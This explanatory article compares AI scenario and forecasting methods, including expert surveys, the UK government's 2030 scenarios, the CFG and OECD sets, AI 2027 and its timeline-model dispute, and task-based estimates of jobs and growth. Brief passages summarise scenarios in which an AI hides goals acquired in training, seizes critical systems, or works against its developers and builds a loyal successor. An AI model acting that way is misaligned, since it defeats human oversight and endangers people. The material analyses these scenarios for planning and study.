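# How AI scenario forecasts are translated into consequences for people and societies, and the limits of the methods

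## What is an AI scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

An AI scenario is a coherent description of one way artificial intelligence could develop over the coming years, often including the consequences for economies, governments and daily life. Research groups, companies and ministries write scenarios because AI changes quickly and nobody has a reliable method for predicting it. A forecast, by contrast, claims that something will happen, or will happen with a certain probability. The two often appear in the same document, so someone choosing a degree or drawing up a budget can easily mistake a scenario that its writers thought merely possible for a forecast.

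This section introduces its terms through the example of AI that can do most remote office work by 2030. Remote office work here means any work a person could do from home with a computer, such as bookkeeping, customer support or drafting contracts.

Suppose a planner writes that AI systems reach this point in 2030, that banks and insurers adopt them first, that professional bodies insist on a human signature, and that firms stop hiring trainees. This story is a scenario because its parts fit together, even if the planner thinks it may have only one chance in twenty of happening. If she publishes it and claims that events will go roughly this way, it becomes a scenario forecast, usually with dates and numbers that others can check. *AI 2027*, a dated story of AI development that a group of forecasters published in 2025, is a scenario forecast. The British government published its scenarios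 for AI in 2030 without claiming to know which would happen, so they are not scenario forecasts.

A capability scenario specifies what AI systems can do by a given date, such as most remote office work by 2030. It leaves open how people use those systems and what effects they have.

A conditional forecast starts from there. "If AI can do most remote office work by 2030, there will be 30% fewer office jobs in 2035" is an estimate on an assumption, and it carries no claim that the assumption will hold. An unconditional forecast allows for every scenario, each weighted by its probability:

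expected outcome = Σ (probability of scenario *i*) × (expected outcome in scenario *i*)

In an invented example, the capability has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, and office jobs fall by 30% if it arrives and by 5% if it doesn't. The unconditional forecast is a 10% fall (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%). A journalist who reports the 30% as "the forecast" overstates the fall threefold. The 10% can also mislead, because it is an average of the two outcomes and jobs don't fall by about 10% in either.

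### Plausible futures and probable ones

Scenarios and forecasts come from two traditions that developed around different questions. Scenario planners ask what could plausibly happen. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the 1950s, when the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, took it up. Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. The standard method today, "intuitive logics", grew out of the work of Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war and other subjects at RAND in the 1950s, and Pierre Wack, Shell's best-known scenario planner. A team studies an organisation and its surroundings, writes a few contrasting futures with an account of how each comes about, and tests strategies against them. The purpose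 is to counter narrow thinking and overconfidence, so a scenario can be useful even if it doesn't come true.

Chermack and colleagues summarise a case at NASA in which leaders judged scenarios as though they were forecasts. In 2005 a new director of the Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre linked NASA with commercial and international partners. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected all three, many because they thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. The partnership idea still contributed to later alliances with industry. The account comes from a study led by someone who had been inside NASA for more than thirty years, so it is better evidence of how people argued than of what the scenarios caused.

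Probability forecasters estimate how likely events are. The psychologist Philip Tetlock is known for tournaments in which people put probabilities on questions with a deadline and a checkable answer, and organisers scored their forecasts. The most accurate forecasters became known as superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites work by Tetlock and Dan Gardner for the finding that pooled forecasts from skilled generalists can match or beat those of experts on well-specified questions.

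It is hard to make a question "well-specified". Before anyone can bet on the office-work example, somebody must decide which tasks count, how many make "most", and who checks. Sarma and colleagues point out that these decisions narrow the question and that AI can meet a narrower definition more easily, which probably makes the dates on prediction platforms earlier than those in expert surveys. Forecasters also like to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, but many questions about advanced AI have no obvious set of similar things. Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI governance, argues for scenario planning on these grounds, though as a complement to forecasting. Most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners still have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

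In current work on AI the traditions have largely run together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, gave a panel of experts written scenarios of slow and rapid progress. According to its *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert put a 28% chance on the slow one by 2030, in which AI is a useful assistant without transformative effects, and 23% on the rapid one, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. (A commenter who checked the full report argued that this summary misreports the answers, so the percentages need some caution.)

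*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) combines a scenario with a forecast in another way. Its title poses a scenario in which AI that does AI research sets off a burst of self-reinforcing progress. The paper then cites some "tentative extrapolations" which suggest that by mid-2028 AI will carry out research projects lasting months. It says only that full automation of AI research within the same period "should be taken seriously", which presents it as plausible without giving a probability.

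Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend deliberately combining scenarios and forecasts. They would have officials use AI forecasts to identify futures that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for, much as defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

Many people who seem to disagree about the future of AI are forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability existence is when the first system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment is when that ability is part of widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable on a significant scale.

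In the office-work example, a laboratory might have its system in 2030. A bank that wants to use it must still connect it to customer records, satisfy a regulator and settle who answers for mistakes, which might take until 2033, and the effect might not show in national employment figures until some years after that. Computer scientists usually forecast the first of these dates and economists the last. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 may therefore both be right, as the RAND team observe. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means in their usage AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people.)

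How long the stages take is disputed. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from being available to being used throughout an economy, has often been slow. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software doesn't require rewiring buildings, though, and the chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues cite both precedents and add that capable AI might speed up its own deployment. Neither precedent settles how long the stages will take, and a count of users, in particular, does not measure how far employers have reorganised work around a product.

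The stages do not explain every disagreement. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The corresponding year was 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the median member of the public. These medians span nine years, even though all three groups were dating the same event at the capability stage.

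### One survey, two dates

A much larger gap appears within a single survey. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the third survey, which 2,778 researchers with publications at leading venues answered in October 2023. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when "full automation of labour" would be feasible, the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the first point by 2047 and the second by 2116.

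The survey team calculated these dates from three pairs of a year and a probability that each researcher gave. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average crossed 50%. People usually call these dates medians, but neither is the middle respondent's answer.

The dates 2047 and 2116 both concern the first stage, capability, because both survey questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues at RAND instead read the 69-year gap as the time between capability and its effects on work, writing that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Elsewhere they also pair the 2047 date with an older, weaker definition, under which machines need only do most professions as well as a typical human. The team state that large language models did the primary drafting of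 their text, while people directed, fact-checked and revised it, catching invented citations and conflated concepts in the drafts. Whether a model or a person introduced the two errors about the survey is unknown, but they are a reason to check the survey's own wording.

Grace and colleagues find the gap surprising because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every job. They do not know what explains the gap but suggest some possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and about which existing job would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a difficult case first may have led respondents to give later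 dates.

Even when the definition stayed the same, the phrasing of the question had a large effect. Some respondents estimated probabilities for given years, while others estimated years for given probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 34 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 17 years.

These figures record what researchers thought in 2023. AI Impacts fielded the fourth round of the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives that round's dates as 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, from 1,580 respondents. The gap had shrunk to 56 years, but AI Impacts still could not fully explain it, and a minister could accurately cite the survey for either date. About one in ten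 of the invited researchers replied. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because they now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

### From a forecast to a decision

Better wording would remove some of this confusion, but probably not all of it. Decision researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" when people cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model of how things work, or on how to value the outcomes. All three kinds of disagreement apply to advanced AI. In one tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and subject experts debated for months, with incentives to persuade each other, and remained far apart on the danger from AI. The dispute over electricity and ChatGPT is about the model of how things work. Sarma and colleagues illustrate the disagreement over values, noting that a government official and a venture capitalist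 could accept identical forecasts and still weigh security against innovation differently.

Even if everyone agreed on a 50% chance that AI can do most remote office work by 2030, a nurse would learn little from that forecast about her own job, which is mostly done at the bedside. She would also need to know whether software will take over record-keeping, whether former office workers will retrain and compete for hospital posts, and whether falling tax receipts will reduce the hospital's budget. Each of these questions needs its own conditional forecast, about deployment or its effects.

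A labour ministry can also change the outcome, so it needs to know more than how likely an event is. The RAND team observe that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that probability. They suggest asking how the outlook changes under different policies, and timing action to the stage that matters. Safety rules should be timed to what AI systems can do, since a dangerous system can do harm before it is widely used. Labour and education policy can wait for observed effects on the economy, which usually leaves more time. Waiting suits unemployment benefits better than training, because a new course may take years to produce its first graduates.

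A firm has to weigh the harm of moving too early against the harm of moving too late. An accountancy practice that stops hiring trainees in 2027 may have nobody to promote in 2033 if clients still want a human to sign the accounts. A rival that keeps hiring may have salaries it cannot cover if clients no longer want that. Both firms face the same 50% probability, but the better choice for each depends on its savings, its clients and how large a loss it could survive.

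## How are AI scenarios built, and where do they branch?

A team that writes AI scenarios has to choose which uncertainties to vary, and each one it adds multiplies the number of possible futures. Ten yes-or-no questions about AI give 1,024 combinations, far more than a minister or manager will read. Most of the team's work is therefore discarding combinations, and its reasons for discarding them shape the final set as much as the evidence about AI does.

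The British Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence and long-term change, built one set of AI scenarios in 2023 and another in 2026. These are a good example of how scenarios are built because the team described its steps.

### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) started with 27 uncertain factors, such as whether AI can improve itself and how far businesses will build it into their work. It grouped these into five "critical uncertainties", which are factors that would strongly affect the outcome but whose course is unknown. The five were capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics.

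For each of the five uncertainties, the team wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For AI capability, the low outcome is AI that improves gradually and answers requests under human oversight, and the high outcome is an early form of AGI that acts without human input and sets its own goals. The team admitted that two outcomes per uncertainty was unrealistically simple, but it kept the number of combinations to a manageable 32 (2⁵).

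The next step was morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of outcomes and striking out the inconsistent ones by comparing outcomes in pairs. The five uncertainties produce 40 pairs, and a single impossible pair rules out eight of the 32 combinations. The team was left with 13. Experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and interesting, and the team wrote a full narrative for each.

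More than 70 experts contributed to the project, but their vote was not a judgement of likelihood, because a quite probable future could lose if it resembled another on the list. The team also worked fast to be ready for an international AI safety summit in November 2023, and warned that it might have missed some evidence.

The Government Office for Science published the second set in June 2026, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The report separates labour displacement from adoption, so that readers don't confuse how widely people use AI with its effect on jobs. This brings the number of uncertainties to six. The report also scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5 instead of using two extremes, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. It presents five of these, the same number as the first set.

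Four of the five scenarios are reworked versions of earlier ones. For example, "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn, and "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier. The Office says that it used the same method as before, but it doesn't say how many combinations it ruled out. The finer scale mostly helped the writers describe futures they already had, rather than sift through 15,625 possible ones. They added one new scenario, Augmented Growth, to give a better balance of risks and opportunities. In 2023 the team had deliberately left out any future that was largely benign.

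### A consistency check on three axes

The example below shows how combinations are struck out and how much this depends on judgement. It uses three of the 2026 uncertainties (capability, adoption and labour displacement), each set to low or high, which gives eight combinations. The verdicts apply the Office's published notes on how its uncertainties affect one another.

| Capability | Adoption | Displacement | Verdict |
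|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Keep |
| Low | Low | High | Strike out: too few employers use AI to displace many workers |
| Low | High | Low | Keep |
| Low | High | High | Doubtful: weaker AI usually displaces fewer people |
| High | Low | Low | Strike out only if capable AI always spreads |
| High | Low | High | Strike out: too few employers use AI to displace many workers |
| High | High | Low | Keep |
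| High | High | High | Keep |

The two combinations with low adoption and high displacement are the easiest to rule out, since AI that employers don't use can hardly replace their staff. But the Office notes that uneven adoption can cause significant displacement. If adoption is low overall but every call centre takes up AI, many people could still lose their jobs.

Whether a team keeps the doubtful row depends on how strictly it applies the assumption that weaker AI displaces fewer people. That is probably true in general, but a cheap, mediocre system might still replace junior staff if employers care more about cost than quality. The Office kept a mild version of this future, which became the Open Frontier scenario.

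The row with high capability and low adoption is consistent, because a laboratory could have an excellent system while hospitals, courts and insurers refuse to use it. A team that removes this row has made a forecast about how technology spreads, and readers who see only the finished scenarios will not know it was removed.

### The five scenarios of 2026

The five scenarios have scores for distribution and security. A high distribution score means that many companies and countries compete at the forefront of AI and that access is cheap and open. A high security score means that AI systems behave as intended and misuse is limited.

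| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power, good data and better designs. People use AI widely but give it little freedom to act. Open Frontier has the same capability score. The main difference is that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come close to the best proprietary ones. Businesses adapt them cheaply, so the adoption and displacement scores rise to 3. Criminals also adapt them, so the security score falls to 2.

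In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, partly because of law and custom and partly because computing power is scarce, and overall unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply the systems that most people rely on, firms hand whole projects to AI, and unemployment reaches the level of a recession. The scenarios have the same level of AI capability but differ by two points on displacement, so a worker can infer fairly little from what AI can do about which scenario she is in.

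In Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at nearly every cognitive task from 2029. The leading AI has also developed hidden goals during training and now controls critical systems.

A score of 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than that of 2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use, so none of the five scenarios describes a standstill. The scores are only rankings, and nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 5. The scoring is also not fully consistent, since Slow Burn scores 3 for access in its narrative but 2 in the annex that compares the two editions.

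### What two assumptions hide

Both editions describe a Britain whose government does nothing new about AI. The Office chose this so that officials could test a policy against a future that did not already include it. As a result, the scenarios leave out an important reaction. In Transformation Economy, tax revenue falls, crowds protest, and AI becomes the decisive issue in politics, yet no British government responds. In reality, voters would push for retraining schemes, taxes or restrictions, and these would change how fast firms adopt AI. The first edition concedes that this lack of government action is implausible.

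The level of unemployment in each scenario is therefore conditional on the British government making no policy response. A young accountant who reads Transformation Economy as a description of her future is implicitly assuming that the government won't try to help her.

The assumption is also hard to apply consistently. The scenarios hold only British policy fixed, while the American government steers its AI companies in several of them and China nationalises its AI sector in Take-Off. But Augmented Growth depends on safety standards agreed among allies, including the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, to which Britain belongs. Britain would probably have to make policy to help set those standards.

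The second assumption is that higher capability generally brings higher adoption. The Government Office for Science states this explicitly and acknowledges that the two might not rise together if access is restricted or if laws and habits stand in the way. As a result, every scenario in the table with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. No scenario matches the struck-out row of the small example, in which AI is very capable but few employers let it do much.

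This omission matters because that future has precedents. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, as the previous section described. Someone who plans with only the five scenarios could see news of a very capable system and prepare for disruption ten years too early. A reader who compares the scenarios may also take the fact that capability and adoption rise together as a finding, when the writers assumed it from the start.

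### Two other sets

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, used a similar method but made different choices. According to its account of the method, CFG staff listed 25 factors, kept nine, and turned each of those into a yes-or-no question. Two of the questions are whether AI has made AI research at least three times as fast and whether one developer is at least a year ahead of the rest. The nine questions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The team ruled out inconsistent pairs and triplets of answers, grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, and revised these over several months with a panel of 20 experts.

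Each of the final nine factors had to be fairly independent of the others. CFG left out job loss because it thought job loss largely followed from how autonomous AI becomes. The British team gave job loss its own axis. Each choice suits different readers. CFG wrote for people who make policy on advanced AI itself, while a labour ministry needs scenarios in which employment varies while AI capability stays the same.

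CFG is unusually frank about another reason for discarding futures. It left out the combination in which powerful open-weight models exist and large-scale misuse does not follow, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay small. The number of CFG scenarios that include misuse is therefore not evidence of how dangerous open-weight models are, because it reflects the team's selection.

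The published version, CFG's *The future of AI*, arranges the results by two broader variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. CFG says it has not defined these variables precisely, so the placement is approximate. The five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. CFG also graphed computing power for them. In these graphs, the computing power used in the largest training runs initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold a year in Take-off. The team chose these rates to match the stories, so the graphs illustrate the scenarios and are not separate evidence for them.

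*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the foresight unit of the OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, has a narrower scope. It describes four scenarios for AI capabilities, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper rates AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity, social interaction and physical manipulation, and gives each scenario two variants. If progress continues, for example, AI is "forgetful" in one variant and works only in digital settings in the other. The variants are useful because AI can be strong in one ability and weak in another, which a single capability score would hide. That difference matters to a care worker, who would want to know about robots in particular, or a translator, who would want to know about language.

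The OECD and the British government disagree about the slowest plausible future. The OECD scenarios, by Hobbs and colleagues, include a plateau at about the level of AI in October 2025, when their evidence ends. In the British scenarios, published eight months later, even the lowest level is well above the AI of 2026. Part of the gap is due to timing, because a stall that begins later leaves AI at a higher level. The rest comes from the British judgement that some further improvement is certain enough to assume. Anyone whose plans depend on AI getting no better should test them against the OECD's first trajectory, because none of the British scenarios covers that case.

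Neither organisation gives its scenarios probabilities, and nor does CFG. Their fast scenarios are similar, but the teams were not fully independent, and some people commented on each other's drafts. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who led the OECD paper, gave comments to CFG, and Hobbs also advised on the 2026 British scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, were on CFG's panel. The OECD's fastest trajectory and the British Take-Off scenario also use almost the same words to describe robots that can handle complex tasks in changing real-world settings.

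### What makes a useful branch point?

A branch point is an event or decision that splits one scenario into different continuations. The British scenarios describe conditions in 2030 and have few clear branch points. For example, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy contain equally capable AI, but the Office names no single event that separates them. CFG opens related scenarios with identical text until a distinctive event divides them, which makes it easier to see what the event changed.

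In its Plateau scenario, for example, a company named FrontierAI is running out of ways to improve its systems by the start of 2027. It starts one last training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used, and the scenario branches on the result. In the first ending, the run brings only small gains, AI shares collapse, and society spends the next two years putting existing tools to good use. In the second, the run produces an agent that stays reliable over long tasks. Competitors copy it, and misuse of a freely available version leads to a wave of cyberattacks.

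The branch depends on an unknown technical fact, whether that much computing power and a new training method are enough. The company makes the same decision in both endings. No law or negotiation could change the answer, but people could try to learn it earlier with smaller experiments, or prepare for both results.

CFG's Arms Race scenario branches on a decision by governments. The team at first assumed that a state-backed race between the United States and China would lead to open conflict. Its experts objected that governments might act more cautiously and settle into a long rivalry, so CFG wrote both endings. The useful questions about this branch are who decides, what they believe at the time, and what might change their minds. A treaty or a hotline between capitals can affect this decision, but not whether FrontierAI's training run succeeds.

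Even people who can influence neither kind of branch can use the distinction to follow events. They can learn about unknown facts from test results and product releases, and about decisions from votes, budgets and speeches. Unlike a discovery, a decision can later be reversed.

A branch is most useful if people can tell which way events have gone while there is still time to act. The result of a large training run would show in the company's products within months, but the AI's hidden goals in the British Take-Off scenario would be much harder to detect. In that scenario, incidents look isolated and repairs look successful, so people could not easily distinguish it from a future in which an equally capable system was safe. The British set does not include that safe future, since its only scenario with a capability score of 5 has a security score of 1. Officials therefore cannot use the set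 to compare the two futures and consider which tests might distinguish them.

The endings should also differ because of the branch, not because of other things the writers changed. Plateau does less well on this point. In its second ending, the successful run leads to disaster only after a rival decides to openly release a similar model, hackers break the safeguards, and governments ignore warnings. Without the open release, the same successful run could have ended quite differently. Finally, the branch should be relevant to the reader. Whether FrontierAI succeeds matters a great deal to an investor in data centres, but probably much less to someone choosing a plumbing apprenticeship, because neither ending would transform plumbing by 2029.

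### How AI 2027 was built

Unlike all of these sets, *AI 2027* tells a single story with dates. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with Lifland, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean and published it in April 2025. He had written a similar year-by-year story of AI progress in 2021. The group wrote the first few months, asked what would probably happen next, and continued until they reached an ending, without starting from a grid of uncertainties. Then they threw the draft away and did it again.

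The group drew on three kinds of material for the story, the first of which was extrapolated trends. It used forecasts of chip production and hardware efficiency to estimate how much computing power the leading AI company would have. CFG, which used these estimates as an upper limit for its own graphs, gives the projected growth as 3.4-fold a year, or nearly twelvefold in two years. Writers can use such trends to estimate how large an AI system a company could train, but not to predict how a president would respond to it.

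Wargames helped with that problem. The group ran about 25, in which people played the heads of AI companies, the American and Chinese governments, and the AI systems themselves. Players chose their moves and had to deal with the results of each other's moves. Wargames can expose reactions that a lone writer would overlook, such as a government taking control of a company earlier than expected. But they are weak evidence of what real leaders would do, because the organisers choose the starting position and the players risk nothing.

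The third source was a timeline model, a set of calculations that estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do the programming work of the best engineers at an AI company, only faster and in many copies. In the story, AI research begins to speed up sharply when this AI arrives, so most of the later dates depend on when that happens.

The AI 2027 story branches in late 2027, when researchers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, find evidence that their most advanced system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese competitor only months behind. In one ending, they keep using Agent-4, it builds a successor loyal to itself, and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, they restrict Agent-4 and rebuild with systems whose reasoning people can monitor,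 and humans stay in control.

This branch is the reverse of the one in Plateau. Agent-4 is untrustworthy in both endings, and only the committee's decision differs. The story therefore cannot show what would happen if the committee stopped a safe system, which is the possibility that opponents of a slowdown have in mind. The hopeful ending also needs some technical luck, because a wise decision to slow down would still have led to a bad result if the safer design had failed.

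The group arrived at the catastrophic ending first, by following what they thought likely. They added the other ending to show a more hopeful outcome that began from nearly the same situation. Nothing in how they wrote the endings implies that the two are equally likely.

### The most likely year and the median year

Many readers took the title to mean that the group expected AGI in 2027. The writers later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians (the years by which they each thought AGI had a 50% chance of having arrived) were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when they published.

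The most likely year and the median year can differ because AI cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed for decades. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over all later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027. But the running total is only 30% at the end of 2027 and 45% at the end of 2028, and it passes 50% during 2029, so the median is 2029.

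A dated story has to happen in some year, so setting it in the most likely one is reasonable. But the forecaster in this example thinks there is a 70% chance that the event comes after 2027 or not at all, so a student who treats 2027 as the expected date will misjudge how much time she has.

### The dispute over the timeline model

One of the model's two methods started from measurements by METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR had found that this length doubled about every seven months over several years, and faster towards the end. The method projected this growth forward to tasks long enough to represent a superhuman coder. The other method estimated when AI would reach the top score on a test of research engineering, and then how much longer it would take to do real work on large, messy projects.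 Computer simulations combined many possible values for each assumption into a range of dates.

In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main objection was to the shape of the projected growth. Besides steady doubling, the first method gave considerable weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, then

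months needed for *n* doublings = 10 × *d* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

However many doublings (*n*) are needed, the total time never exceeds 10 × *d*, where *d* is the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes five months, AI would complete infinitely long tasks within 50 months. The starting point therefore matters very little. Suppose, for illustration, that a superhuman coder must handle tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. AI that starts at 15 minutes needs 13 doublings and AI that starts at 15 seconds needs 19, but both would reach that level within the same 50 months.

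| Starting task length | Doublings needed | Steady five-month doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 | 65 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 19 | 95 months | 43 months |

Under steady doubling, the weaker AI, which starts out sixty times worse, arrives two and a half years later. Under accelerating doubling, it arrives only six months later. Titotal found the same behaviour in the actual model, where even absurdly short starting tasks hardly delayed the forecast date. This is a serious problem for a forecast that seems to rest on measurements of current AI, because the date depends mostly on the assumption about acceleration and very little on those measurements.

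Titotal also criticized the model's assumption that AI would speed up research well before it could replace programmers. This assumption fitted poorly with past progress when titotal ran it backwards. Another complaint was that a graph the group had shared publicly showed a curve the model did not produce.

Lifland, who had led the work on the model, accepted several of the criticisms and corrected errors. He and his colleagues defended the idea of accelerating growth. They argued that if AI eventually does every task better than people, no task is too long for it, so its task length is infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth has to accelerate at some point. The argument is sound if AI does reach that level, but it does not establish that the acceleration had already begun in 2025 or that 10% is the right figure, and the dates depend on both.

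The group also noted that their final estimates accounted for factors outside the model and were generally later than its results. Including these factors makes the forecast more sensible but harder to check, because nobody can rerun another person's overall judgement.

In December 2025 they replaced the model. The new version's forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the old one's, mainly because they assumed AI would speed up research less while it could still do only part of the work. Among other assumptions, titotal had criticized the old model's assumption about this speedup.

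A three-year delay affects some parts of the story more than others. The committee could face much the same dilemma over Agent-4 in 2030 as it does in 2027. But the lead over China, the supply of chips and the people in government would all be different by then, and the committee's decision depends on the size of that lead.

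## How does a scenario about AI capability become an estimate of jobs, wages and growth?

To turn a capability scenario into an estimate of jobs or wages, an economist has to work out which tasks at work the AI can do, whether it does them cheaply and reliably enough, how many firms adopt it, how those firms reorganise, and how much labour they still want to hire. Unemployment differs so much between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the two British scenarios with equally capable AI, because they rest on different assumptions about these steps. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed economists, AI specialists and forecasters, suggests that experts also disagree more about these later steps than about the technology.

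### The chain in one claims department

In this invented example, an insurer employs 100 people to settle claims for damaged cars and homes. By 2030, AI can read the documents, check them against the policy, estimate damage from photographs and draft letters to customers. These tasks take up 60% of the staff's hours.

The AI must also be worth what the insurer pays for the software and for people to check its work. Suppose this is true of 70% of those tasks, or 42% of all hours (0.60 × 0.70). If AI cuts the time spent on these tasks by 40%, the department saves 16.8% of its hours (0.42 × 0.40) and could settle the same claims with about 83 people.

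The software may not reduce the number of jobs. If the insurer gives it to everyone and changes nothing else, each employee gains about 80 minutes a day, which may go into more careful letters or longer phone calls. To save on salaries, managers have to redistribute the files so that fewer people handle them. Lower costs may also let the insurer cut its prices and attract customers. If the number of claims rises by 20%, the department needs all 100 people again.

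Even if the insurer shrinks to 83 people, it may never dismiss anyone. If five people leave each year, it can reach that number by not hiring for about three and a half years. AI then affects the people who would have applied for those jobs, most of them young, and layoff counts don't include them.

Scenario writers divide this chain in different places. In the scenarios that Karger and colleagues gave their respondents, AI has a capability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Respondents therefore only have to estimate adoption and its effects. Someone who lowers their estimate of the effect on jobs because "the AI might be too expensive" counts cost twice.

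### What exposure measures count

In the example, the claims staff have an exposure of 60%, which is the share of their tasks that AI could perform or speed up. Researchers usually take an occupation's tasks from O\*NET, an American government database of occupations, and rate them one by one. In widely used estimates from 2024, Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with additional software, could at least halve the time the task takes without losing quality.

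The ratings depend on how finely someone divides up a job. One of the five main tasks that O\*NET lists for economists is teaching the theories and methods of economics. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks this down into smaller tasks such as planning a course, preparing slides, answering questions, marking problem sets and reading students' facial expressions. A rater who thinks of slides and marking will call teaching exposed, but one who thinks of noticing that a student is lost may not.

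A high exposure score does not mean jobs will disappear. The insurer's staff have the same 60% exposure whether the department shrinks to 83 people or stays at 100. AI can make highly exposed workers more valuable if it takes over their routine work and customers want more of the work that remains. People with little exposure can still be worse off, as a nurse might be if former office workers competed for her job.

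Exposure scores also depend on which AI the raters had in mind. Ratings based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, are of little use for estimating jobs in the British Take-Off scenario, which assumes far stronger AI. An economist would have to rate the tasks again for an AI that nobody has yet been able to test.

### From tasks to growth

There is a simple way to get from tasks to the whole economy, which Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, derives from a result in growth accounting called Hulten's theorem:

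productivity gain ≈ (share of the economy's tasks that AI affects) × (average cost saving on those tasks)

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Each task counts in proportion to its share of GDP, so making a task cheaper has little effect on productivity if the task makes up a small share of GDP.

Acemoglu starts with an estimate that about 20% of the economy's tasks are exposed to AI. He assumes that firms could profitably use AI for about 23% of these within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. For the savings, he uses experiments in which AI reduced labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%. The productivity gain is therefore

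4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.7%

This is the total gain over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

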